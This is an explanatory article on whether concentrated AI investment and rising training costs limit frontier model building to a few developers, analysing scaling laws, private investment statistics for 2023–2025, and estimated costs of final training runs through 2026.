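# Concentration of AI training spending and who can build frontier models

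## What a frontier model is and what the argument claims

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write computer code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, chatbots made by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because these companies spend very large sums building them, many people conclude that only a few well-funded developers can build frontier models. That conclusion depends on several separate claims about investment, computing and cost, and some are better supported than others.

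The literature also defines "frontier" by training computation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training computation when it was released. This definition makes frontier models expensive almost automatically, and it excludes any cheap model that equals the best. A good reason to define the frontier by capability instead is that doing so leaves open whether a frontier model can be cheap.

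### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. It starts with pre-training, in which the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) predicting each next one, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and rewards it for good outputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

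Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer trains each model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. More computing during inference can also improve the answers, because many recent models write out long intermediate steps before they reply.

People in the field measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that it takes. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed.) A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues say the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

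### Why developers keep buying more computing

Developers spend on computing because its effect on a model is unusually predictable. Researchers describe the effect with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation behind it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave an early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), proposed the form that most later work uses. Their fitted numbers were off, because their fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and got the following (two of the numbers are rounded here):

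$$L = 1.8172 + 482/N^{0.3478} + 2085/D^{0.3658}$$

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. No model of any size can get below the constant 1.8172, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited data. Both terms shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow. The best use of a budget is to raise *N* and *D* together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

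Putting numbers into the formula shows how slowly. Each row below uses a hundred times the computation of the row above it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | 0.030 |

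Returns diminish sharply, with the first hundredfold increase lowering the loss by 0.088 and the next by only 0.039. The lower rows are extrapolations, because most of the models behind the formula had fewer than 16 billion parameters, and nobody can be sure that the curve holds at much larger scales. The last row also requires 140 trillion tokens, which money alone does not supply. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on more efficient model designs, treats the shortage of good text as an emerging bottleneck.

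Developers pay for small reductions in loss partly because loss is a poor guide to usefulness. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a direct measurement such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly, while a capability such as writing working programs can appear rather abruptly. A small drop in loss may be worth a great deal to customers or very little, and the formula doesn't predict which. So far, developers have bet that it will be worth a great deal. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic said that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

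### Three sums that are easy to confuse

News about AI spending mixes at least three quantities. Private investment is venture capital and similar funding for privately held companies. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, and most of the best-known totals belong to very large listed firms. A developer's yearly spending is what it pays to make and run its models, including rent for computing, salaries and electricity.

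For a single developer, the three figures can differ enormously. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in late May 2026 and that its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Its capital expenditure for the whole first half of the year was only $482 million. That figure is small because Anthropic has mostly rented its computing from suppliers that buy the chips, so on capital expenditure alone it would look like a minor player. The company has now begun to buy some chips itself, which will move money between these headings even where the amount of computing stays the same.

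In one of these arrangements, an investor puts a dollar into Anthropic in the May round, and it counts as private investment. Anthropic then pays it to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centres, and it becomes part of Anthropic's yearly spending. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to an extract from SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) published. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips it rents out, and the money it spent on them was capital expenditure. If the rent pays for the chips, anyone who adds up private investment, yearly spending and capital expenditure counts the same dollar three times.

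This simplifies the actual flows of money. Anthropic also pays its bills from revenue, and SpaceX may have bought a given chip well before receiving the rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic and also rent computing to it, so part of an investment can return to the investor as payment for computing.

Commitments are promises to spend in later years. The $542 billion to $567 billion that Forlini reports for Anthropic's future computing and infrastructure includes contracts that run for as long as 20 years. A developer's yearly computing bill is also much more than the cost of training one model. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, which includes a lot of work other than the training runs that produce released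 models.

### The argument in premises

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Cottier and colleagues. They found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and inferred that soon only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, adds a feedback loop in which computing makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for the next round of computing. With the investment figures added, the full argument is as follows.

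1. Most private investment in AI companies goes to building models and the infrastructure under them, rather than to applications.
2. A few firms receive most of that money.
3. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising.
4. No much cheaper route to the frontier exists.
5. Therefore only a few actors can build frontier models.

The claim about where investment goes would be false if application companies, which sell products usually built on models someone else trained, drew the larger share. It would also be false if the "models and infrastructure" category consisted mostly of firms that don't train models. That category's share in 2025 was only slightly more than half, even counting firms that manage and process data.

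The argument depends less on this premise than its place at the top of the list suggests. Even if application companies took nine-tenths of all private investment, the conclusion would stand if only five organisations could afford to build a frontier model. Google can pay for frontier models out of its own profits, so it need not appear in the private investment figures at all.

The premise that a few firms receive most of the money is about shares, but the conclusion depends on amounts. A firm with 2% of a very large total may still have enough to build a frontier model. If the tenth or twentieth largest recipient could pay for one, the premise would not support the conclusion even if it were true.

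The rise in training costs is an empirical trend that could end in two ways. Cheaper chips and better methods might lower costs faster than larger training runs raise them, or developers might stop scaling up because the returns had become too small. Bengio and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, warning that companies may cut back sharply if their investments fail to bring in revenue. The cost of training a frontier model could then level off, and more organisations could afford it over time.

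The most contested premise is that there is no cheaper way to build a frontier model. It would be refuted if even one developer clearly matched the best models of the day with a small fraction of the leaders' total spending and without using the leaders' own models. The last condition is there to exclude distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is cheap and often works well, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

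### Being first and catching up

"Can build frontier models" can mean being able to reach a new level of capability before anyone else, or being able to match that level months or years later, when the leaders have usually moved on. More actors can do the second, and their number grows over time.

Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. The performance a developer gets depends on how much money it invests, how much computation a dollar buys and how well its methods turn computation into performance. The last two improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, for the largest spender as well as everyone else. Followers can therefore reach last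 year's frontier while the leader, using the same improvements and more money, sets a new one.

Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget would reach the leader's present level in roughly 1.3 to 3.3 years. Pilz and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years, and including this shortens the delay to roughly 1.1 to 2.2 years. Distillation can shorten it further. If a developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, people who only want to use or adapt that model don't have to wait at all.

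*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for separating the ability to reach the frontier from the ability to match earlier models. It estimates how much computation and better methods each contributed to the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, the computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. These findings are good evidence that no developer can reach the frontier cheaply, but equally good evidence against extending that premise to developers who come later.

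The study relies mainly on one test, and its data end in early 2025. It also calculates computation from parameters and tokens, which probably leaves out much of what developers now use for post-training.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era (2026)* takes the opposing side, arguing that each extra dollar spent on training was buying less advantage over openly available models. Even if that is right, it would not refute the claim about who reaches the frontier first, because a developer whose lead is shrinking is still ahead.

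The value of the lead depends on how a model is used. Latecomers lose little on tasks where performance can only get so good. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody needs the best one. Where models compete head to head, as in financial trading, Pilz and colleagues expect even a slight advantage to bring outsized rewards. This distinction also matters for national security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, argues that a determined state "can always build last year's model", which is useful but may be weaker than what its adversaries are running.

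## Where private AI investment goes

The claim that most private investment in AI companies goes to models and infrastructure rests on the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Investors put $344.7 billion into privately held AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. About 51% of the 2025 total went to companies in two categories, "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance" and data management and processing. The claim is therefore barely true for 2025, and by the same measure it was clearly false for 2024.

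### How the count works

The investment figures come from Quid, a firm that uses software to analyse large collections of text. Stanford HAI describes the method in an appendix. Quid holds profiles of more than eight million companies. It takes financial data from Capital IQ, a commercial database, and fills gaps from another, Crunchbase. It searches the companies' descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeps companies that have received more than $1.5 million over roughly the past decade. Software then groups companies with similarly worded descriptions, and these groups are the basis of the 25 "focus areas" in the 2026 report.

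A search like this can count all of the investment in a drug developer that mentions machine learning on its website, even if AI is a small part of its business. It is also likely to misclassify some firms. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2026), which draws on the same data, warns that keywords and industry tags may put some generative AI firms in the wrong category.

"Private investment" here means the private sale of new shares or debt to selected investors. It is broader than venture capital because it also includes, for example, bonds that a data-centre company sells privately. Stanford HAI reports acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings separately. Together with private investment, these came to $581.7 billion in 2025. The $1.5 billion that CoreWeave, a company that runs data centres for AI, raised by listing its shares in March 2025 counts as a public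 offering, not private investment.

The largest omission is internal spending by publicly traded companies such as Google, which is why Our World in Data says the figures underestimate global spending on AI.

### The share from 2023 to 2025

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* give figures for 2023 and 2024, respectively, in nearly the same categories. The table uses each year's figures as first published.

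| Year | All private AI investment | AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | Data management and processing | Share of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $96.0 billion | $18.3 billion | $5.5 billion | 25% |
| 2024 | $150.8 billion | $37.3 billion | $16.6 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $143.2 billion | $31.6 billion | 51% |

For 2025 the calculation is:

$$\frac{143.2 + 31.6}{344.7} = \frac{174.8}{344.7} \approx 50.7\%$$

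The larger category alone is about 42% of the total, so the word "most" depends on adding data management and processing.

The two categories make up about 57% of the combined investment in the 25 focus areas for 2025, but that sum is $309.0 billion, which is $35.7 billion less than the total. Stanford HAI does not explain the gap. It may list only the largest areas, or some companies may never be assigned an area, because Quid's map holds at most 7,000 companies and the search may find more. The 2024 figures have a similar gap of $27.0 billion.

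If we accept Quid's sorting, the two categories' share is between 51% and 61%. It is 51% if none of the missing $35.7 billion went to companies that would fit the two categories, and 61% if all of it did.

Changes to the categories make it harder to compare years. The 2026 edition added the word "models" to the name of the first category and dropped an older one, natural language processing and customer support. If a company was moved from one category to another, its funding would look like a shift in investment. This probably explains little of the rise between 2024 and 2025, because the dropped category held only $4.2 billion in 2024. Moving all of it into the first category would raise the first category's 2024 share from 36% to about 38%. Quid also keeps adding companies to its database, and later editions put the 2023 total at $104.3 billion instead of $96.0 billion.

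Investment outside the two categories also grew, from $96.9 billion in 2024 to $169.9 billion in 2025, an increase of about 75%. Its share of the total fell only because investment in the two categories more than tripled.

### What the largest category contains

OpenAI and Anthropic evidently belong in the first category, since both earlier editions attribute its size to large investments in them, along with Inflection AI for 2023 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for 2024. But the label would also fit a firm that rents out data centres, or one that sells software for checking whether a bank's AI systems comply with the law. Stanford HAI advises against treating the category as a precise measure of any one activity. It reads the figures as evidence of growing investment in the "foundational layers of the AI ecosystem", which is a much weaker claim than saying the money goes to training frontier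 models.

Some related categories are hard to place. A company that stores and cleans business records would fit under data management and processing even if it never trained a model. Cloud computing and semiconductors are separate categories, although training a frontier model requires computers and chips. Whether the total passes half depends on which of these categories are added to the first.

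| Focus areas included | Investment in 2025 | Share of all private AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| The same, plus cloud computing and semiconductors | $157.9 billion | 46% |
| The same as the first row, plus data management and processing | $174.8 billion | 51% |
| All four areas | $189.5 billion | 55% |

One could argue for any of these rows, but the second seems closest to what frontier training physically requires, and it comes to less than half.

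Some companies also fall into unexpected categories. Physical Intelligence, a startup that raised $600 million in November 2025, builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. A text search might well put it under robotics, although its main business is training models. Mercor, which raised $350 million in October, finds experts to help AI labs train their models. Its work is paid for from its customers' training budgets, but its description doesn't clearly place it in the first category.

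A deeper problem is that Quid classifies money by the company that receives it, not by what the company spends it on. A dollar invested in OpenAI counts the same whether it pays for training, answering users' questions or a sales team. OpenAI also does much more than train models. In May 2025, for example, it agreed to acquire IO, a hardware startup, for $6.5 billion so that it could develop consumer devices.

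The two earlier editions describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies "specifically building AI applications". This is partly true, though it looks like a slip: ChatGPT is an application, and OpenAI sells it directly to the public. The largest developers build both models and applications, and Quid's data cannot show how much of the investment in them goes to each.

### Application companies and their customers

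The 20 areas other than quantum computing and the four in the table received $116.4 billion in 2025, or 34% of the total. The largest were the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines with network connections) at $14.6 billion, medical and healthcare at $11.8 billion, and pharmaceuticals at $10.6 billion. Most companies in these 20 areas probably sell products for a particular industry or task, though some, such as makers of self-driving cars, train their own specialised models. If the whole unexplained gap also belonged to these areas, their share would be 44%.

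An application company can raise as much as a new lab. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, had raised $2 billion that July. Investors seem to think a company can be worth billions without building general-purpose models. Anysphere could also spend part of its money on training, even though it is an application company.

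AI developers' revenue, which is separate from the money investors put in, varies widely. Stanford HAI reproduces revenue estimates collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. The next largest in the comparison were xAI at $428 million and Mistral, a French developer, at $400 million. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had $53 million. The estimates rest partly on press reports, and Stanford HAI treats them as a rough guide. But Anthropic's revenue is about 44 times xAI's, a gap far too large for errors in the estimates to explain.

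These sums include what people pay for finished products such as chatbots, so some of the spending on applications goes to the companies that train the models. Those companies can then spend this revenue on more training, and investment statistics don't count it. Private investment is therefore an increasingly incomplete measure of what the largest developers can afford.

Applications can be valuable even where they earn little revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in a study summarised by Stanford HAI, asked users how much money they would accept to give up generative AI tools for a month. From the answers, they estimated that the tools were worth $172 billion a year to American users in early 2026, beyond what those users paid. Most of the tools were free or nearly free.

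### A few very large deals

The average AI deal in 2025 was worth $66.5 million, 46% more than in 2024, but 86% of deals with a known value were below $50 million. A small number of very large deals pulled the average up.

| Size of deal | Number in 2024 | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 |
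| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 |
| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 |
| Total | 3,538 | 5,505 |

The 28 deals above $1 billion were about 0.5% of all deals. Stanford HAI does not give their total value, but it was at least $81.3 billion, or 24% of all private AI investment. That minimum includes four deals of known size, in which OpenAI raised $40 billion, Anthropic $13 billion, Anysphere $2.3 billion and Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion. The real share is probably a good deal higher, because the minimum counts each of the other 24 deals as only $1 billion.

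OpenAI's deal alone decides whether the two main categories received most of the money. If Quid counted the full $40 billion under the first category in 2025, taking it out of both the category and the total gives:

$$\frac{174.8 - 40}{344.7 - 40} = \frac{134.8}{304.7} \approx 44\%$$

The calculation without OpenAI shows that the 51% is a fragile description of the industry, because it depends on one company's fundraising in one year. Still, excluding OpenAI would be a strange way to measure investment in frontier models. The company's $40 billion was nearly an eighth of all private investment in AI that year, which is evidence for the separate claim that a few firms receive most of the money.

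Smaller companies are still getting funded, however. The number of newly funded AI companies rose 71% in 2025, to 3,499. The number of deals between $100 million and $500 million rose 96%, while the number above $1 billion rose 87%, so Stanford HAI's description of deal growth as strongest at the upper end is only loosely true.

Investors made 58 deals above $500 million in 2025. Some companies may account for more than one of them, and many don't intend to train a general-purpose model. Still, quite a few companies could have raised enough to build a frontier model if it cost only $1 billion, whereas if it cost $20 billion, only OpenAI, of the four companies named here, raised enough in a single deal.

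### An independent count, and figures for 2026

The OECD counts AI investment separately in its policy brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, using data from Preqin, a company that tracks private investment funds. Szczepanski (2026), in *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital*, reports from the brief that AI companies received $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, which was 61% of all venture capital worldwide, up from 30% in 2022. This total is $86 billion below Quid's, as one would expect from a count restricted to venture capital.

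The OECD's 61% and Quid's 51% measure different things. The OECD figure compares AI companies with all other companies that raise venture capital. It does not show how AI companies divide the money between models and applications, so it cannot confirm the claim about where AI investment goes.

The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) finds that deals above $1 billion made up roughly half of the value of AI investment. This is consistent with the minimum of 24% from Quid's data and suggests that the true share in Quid's data is also much higher. The two shares need not match, since the OECD counts only venture capital.

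Crunchbase put AI's share of venture capital at roughly 50% for 2025, against the OECD's 61%, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone*. The gap may come partly from how each defines venture funding and partly from which companies each counts as AI companies. A gap that large is a good reason not to read much into Quid's 51%, which is less than one percentage point above half.

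Venture capital is a small part of what the world spends on AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that companies and governments in the European Union invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023, about 2.4 times the OECD's total for AI venture capital that year. The method is new and the estimate is an upper figure, but it gives some idea of how much existing organisations invest in AI themselves.

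Only partial figures are available for 2026. AlgeriaTech reports that global venture funding reached about $297 billion in the first quarter and that 80% of it went to AI. That would be roughly $238 billion, nearly as much as the OECD counted for the whole of 2025. The comparison is rough because AlgeriaTech is a secondary source and probably used a different database. Anthropic's $65 billion deal in late May also suggests that investment is rising, since it alone equals 45% of what Quid's largest category received in 2025. Model builders' share will probably be well above half for 2026, unless investment in other AI companies grows at a similar pace. The OECD warns that venture capital runs in cycles, and a year dominated by so few deals could easily be followed by a very different one.

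### Countries and Chinese state funds

American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, or 83% of the world total. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. Europe as a whole received $20.9 billion. The imbalance is larger for generative AI, where American companies received $163.6 billion and those in China and Europe together received $4.7 billion. Companies in California alone received $218 billion of all private AI investment, more than three-fifths of the world total.

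New AI companies are less concentrated in the United States than investment is. Investors funded 1,953 new AI companies there, compared with 172 in Britain and 161 in China. The United States had about 12 times as many as China, but 23 times as much investment. American companies raised more on average, largely because they got the biggest deals.

The figure for China leaves out much of what the state contributes. Chinese governments run guidance funds, which invest public money in companies to earn a return and advance official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into companies between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. The state may well have provided more than private investors, who put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025, according to Quid.

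Adding the two sums gives China about $316 billion, against $757 billion of private investment in the United States since 2013, which reduces the American lead from 5.7 times to 2.4 times. The adjustment is crude because the periods differ, American public funding is missing, and some Chinese money may be counted twice if Quid recorded deals in which guidance funds took part. It is also a poor guide to 2025, when the private gap was much wider than the long-run average. Spread evenly over 24 years, the guidance funds' $184 billion comes to less than $8 billion a year, and adding that to China's 2025 figure would still leave the United States with about 14 times as much.

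In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, 11 times Quid's figure for private investment in Chinese AI companies that year. The fund would take years to spend, and only part of it will go to AI. Listed Chinese companies such as Alibaba also develop models with their own money, which Quid's private total excludes, as it does Google's.

Private investment has been a poor guide to how close each country is to the frontier. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. Chinese developers may have far more money than Quid counts, or they may need far less because they can learn from the leaders' work. The investment figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not include the cost of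 a training run or how much of that cost a follower can avoid.

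## What one frontier training run costs

Investment totals are hard to interpret without knowing the cost of the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce a released model. Developers almost never publish that cost, so nearly all available figures are outsiders' estimates. The largest run known to outsiders produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and probably cost between $750 million and $1.5 billion, depending on the accounting. Some of Anthropic's best models from the same year seem to have cost much less.

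### The formula

An outsider estimates the number of operations in the run, works out how many hours of chip time they would take, and multiplies by the price of an hour:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies this version to two Chinese developers. The peak is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3600 converts seconds into hours.

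Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation the run would need:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 400 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of about 400 million chip-hours costs about $800 million. It would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about five and a half months. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size outsiders estimate for GPT-4, takes 16 million chip-hours and costs about $32 million on the same assumptions.

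The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs. The cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run varies as follows.

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $420 million | $560 million | $840 million |
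| 35% | $600 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| 15% | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for an American developer's pre-training, because Denain and Wu chose low values for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips.

A rougher method gives a similar answer. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumes that a chip costs $10,000 a year and sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which works out to about $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Operating costs add 50% to 100%, so the example run would cost $750 million to $1 billion.

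Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at $490 million for 246 million H100-hours. That is about $2 an hour, so the gap between $490 million and $800 million comes entirely from the number of chip-hours. To fit 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 246 million hours, xAI would have needed 57% utilisation, which is unusually high. xAI may have done some of the training with less precise numbers, which let a chip do more operations per second. The formula gives about $525 million with the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit numbers. Alternatively, the FLOP and chip-hour estimates may not quite agree, since Epoch AI had to assume how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

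### The 2024 study and its forecast

Most discussion of training costs draws on work by Cottier and colleagues. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. Of these, 41 met their top-ten definition of a frontier model. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for buying and 90 for renting.

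They costed the runs in two ways. The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price that cloud companies charged at the time. The method they prefer adds the cost of electricity to the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which leaves it worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The hardware part of the cost is then:

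$$\text{amortised cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.32$$

At a yearly depreciation rate of 0.32, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would cost about $1.10 an hour before electricity ($30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours). Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think those estimates are too high for frontier developers, most of which own their chips or negotiate private rates.

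Amortised cost makes sense for a company that will keep using its chips after the run, but it understates what a newcomer must raise if it can't rent chips. GPT-4's amortised training cost was $40 million, whereas buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

The amortised cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gives 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours and would share any error in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

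Google's chips, called TPUs, are another weak point in the estimates. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost. For one version, they averaged its estimated production cost, about $2,200, with the price of a comparable chip, about $12,100. When they left out models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth in training costs rose to about 3 times a year. The guess also affects comparisons between developers. Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, comes out at $30 million, less than GPT-4.

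The forecast of billion-dollar runs by 2027 extends the trend from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, about 3.8 years before the start of 2027:

$$\$40 \text{ million} \times 2.4^{3.8} \approx \$1.1 \text{ billion}$$

Replacing 2.4 with the ends of the confidence interval gives $560 million and $2.3 billion. The forecast of "about a billion dollars" was therefore the middle of a fourfold range, which doesn't account for error in the GPT-4 estimate.

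### Faster growth since 2020

Training costs have grown faster when measured from a later start date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that they grow 3.5 times a year, and *Sovereign by necessity?* dates that rate from 2020. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, so the three figures are fairly consistent, although they cover different periods.

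The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest run would cost $4.7 billion by the start of 2027, more than four times the original forecast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise even faster. Cottier and colleagues report that he said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. The first prediction looks too high, at least for OpenAI, since Denain and Wu estimate that all of the company's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million combined.

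### Where costs stood in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's data, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. That much computation would take about 750 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, which would cost about $1.5 billion at $2 an hour.

For comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites training costs of $50,000 for GPT-2 and $2.1 million for GPT-3 from Epoch AI's database. The estimates in this table don't all use the same method, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

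| Model | Year | Estimated cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $50,000 | Epoch AI's database |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $2.1 million | Epoch AI's database |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | 246 million H100-hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $1.5 billion | Formula, at $2 an hour |

At rental prices, the billion-dollar run arrived a few months earlier than forecast. But Cottier and colleagues forecast amortised cost, which was about half the rental figure in their data. By that measure GPT-6 Astra cost about $750 million, a little below the $860 million that growth of 2.4 times a year implies for September 2026. Scaling up Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 in proportion to FLOP gives $920 million, a little above the forecast. The forecast has held up well on either estimate. The faster rate implies $3.2 billion for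 the same month, so it has not held up, at least since GPT-4.

OpenAI may also have used newer chips that do more work per dollar than the H100, which would probably make all of these figures for GPT-6 Astra too high. Even with 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, the formula gives $5.3 billion, so no model that outsiders can assess has reached Amodei's $10 billion figure.

Estimates for the months before GPT-6 Astra were lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The record cost had only about doubled each year since GPT-4. Growth in the record for computation has also slowed, and the record less than doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. It's hard to know how much of this slowdown is real, because many of the newest models have no estimate.

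The most informative statement from a developer in 2026 came from Anthropic and concerns much smaller runs. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new benchmark records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this limit includes post-training and that many of the models used "considerably less". By the formula, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $160 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, and $560 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour.

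Some of the largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks that Anthropic's Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for the first of them, which would cost about $480 million. He also suspects that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If he is right, the smaller model's FLOP count may leave out an expensive run it depended on. These are informed guesses that Anthropic has not confirmed.

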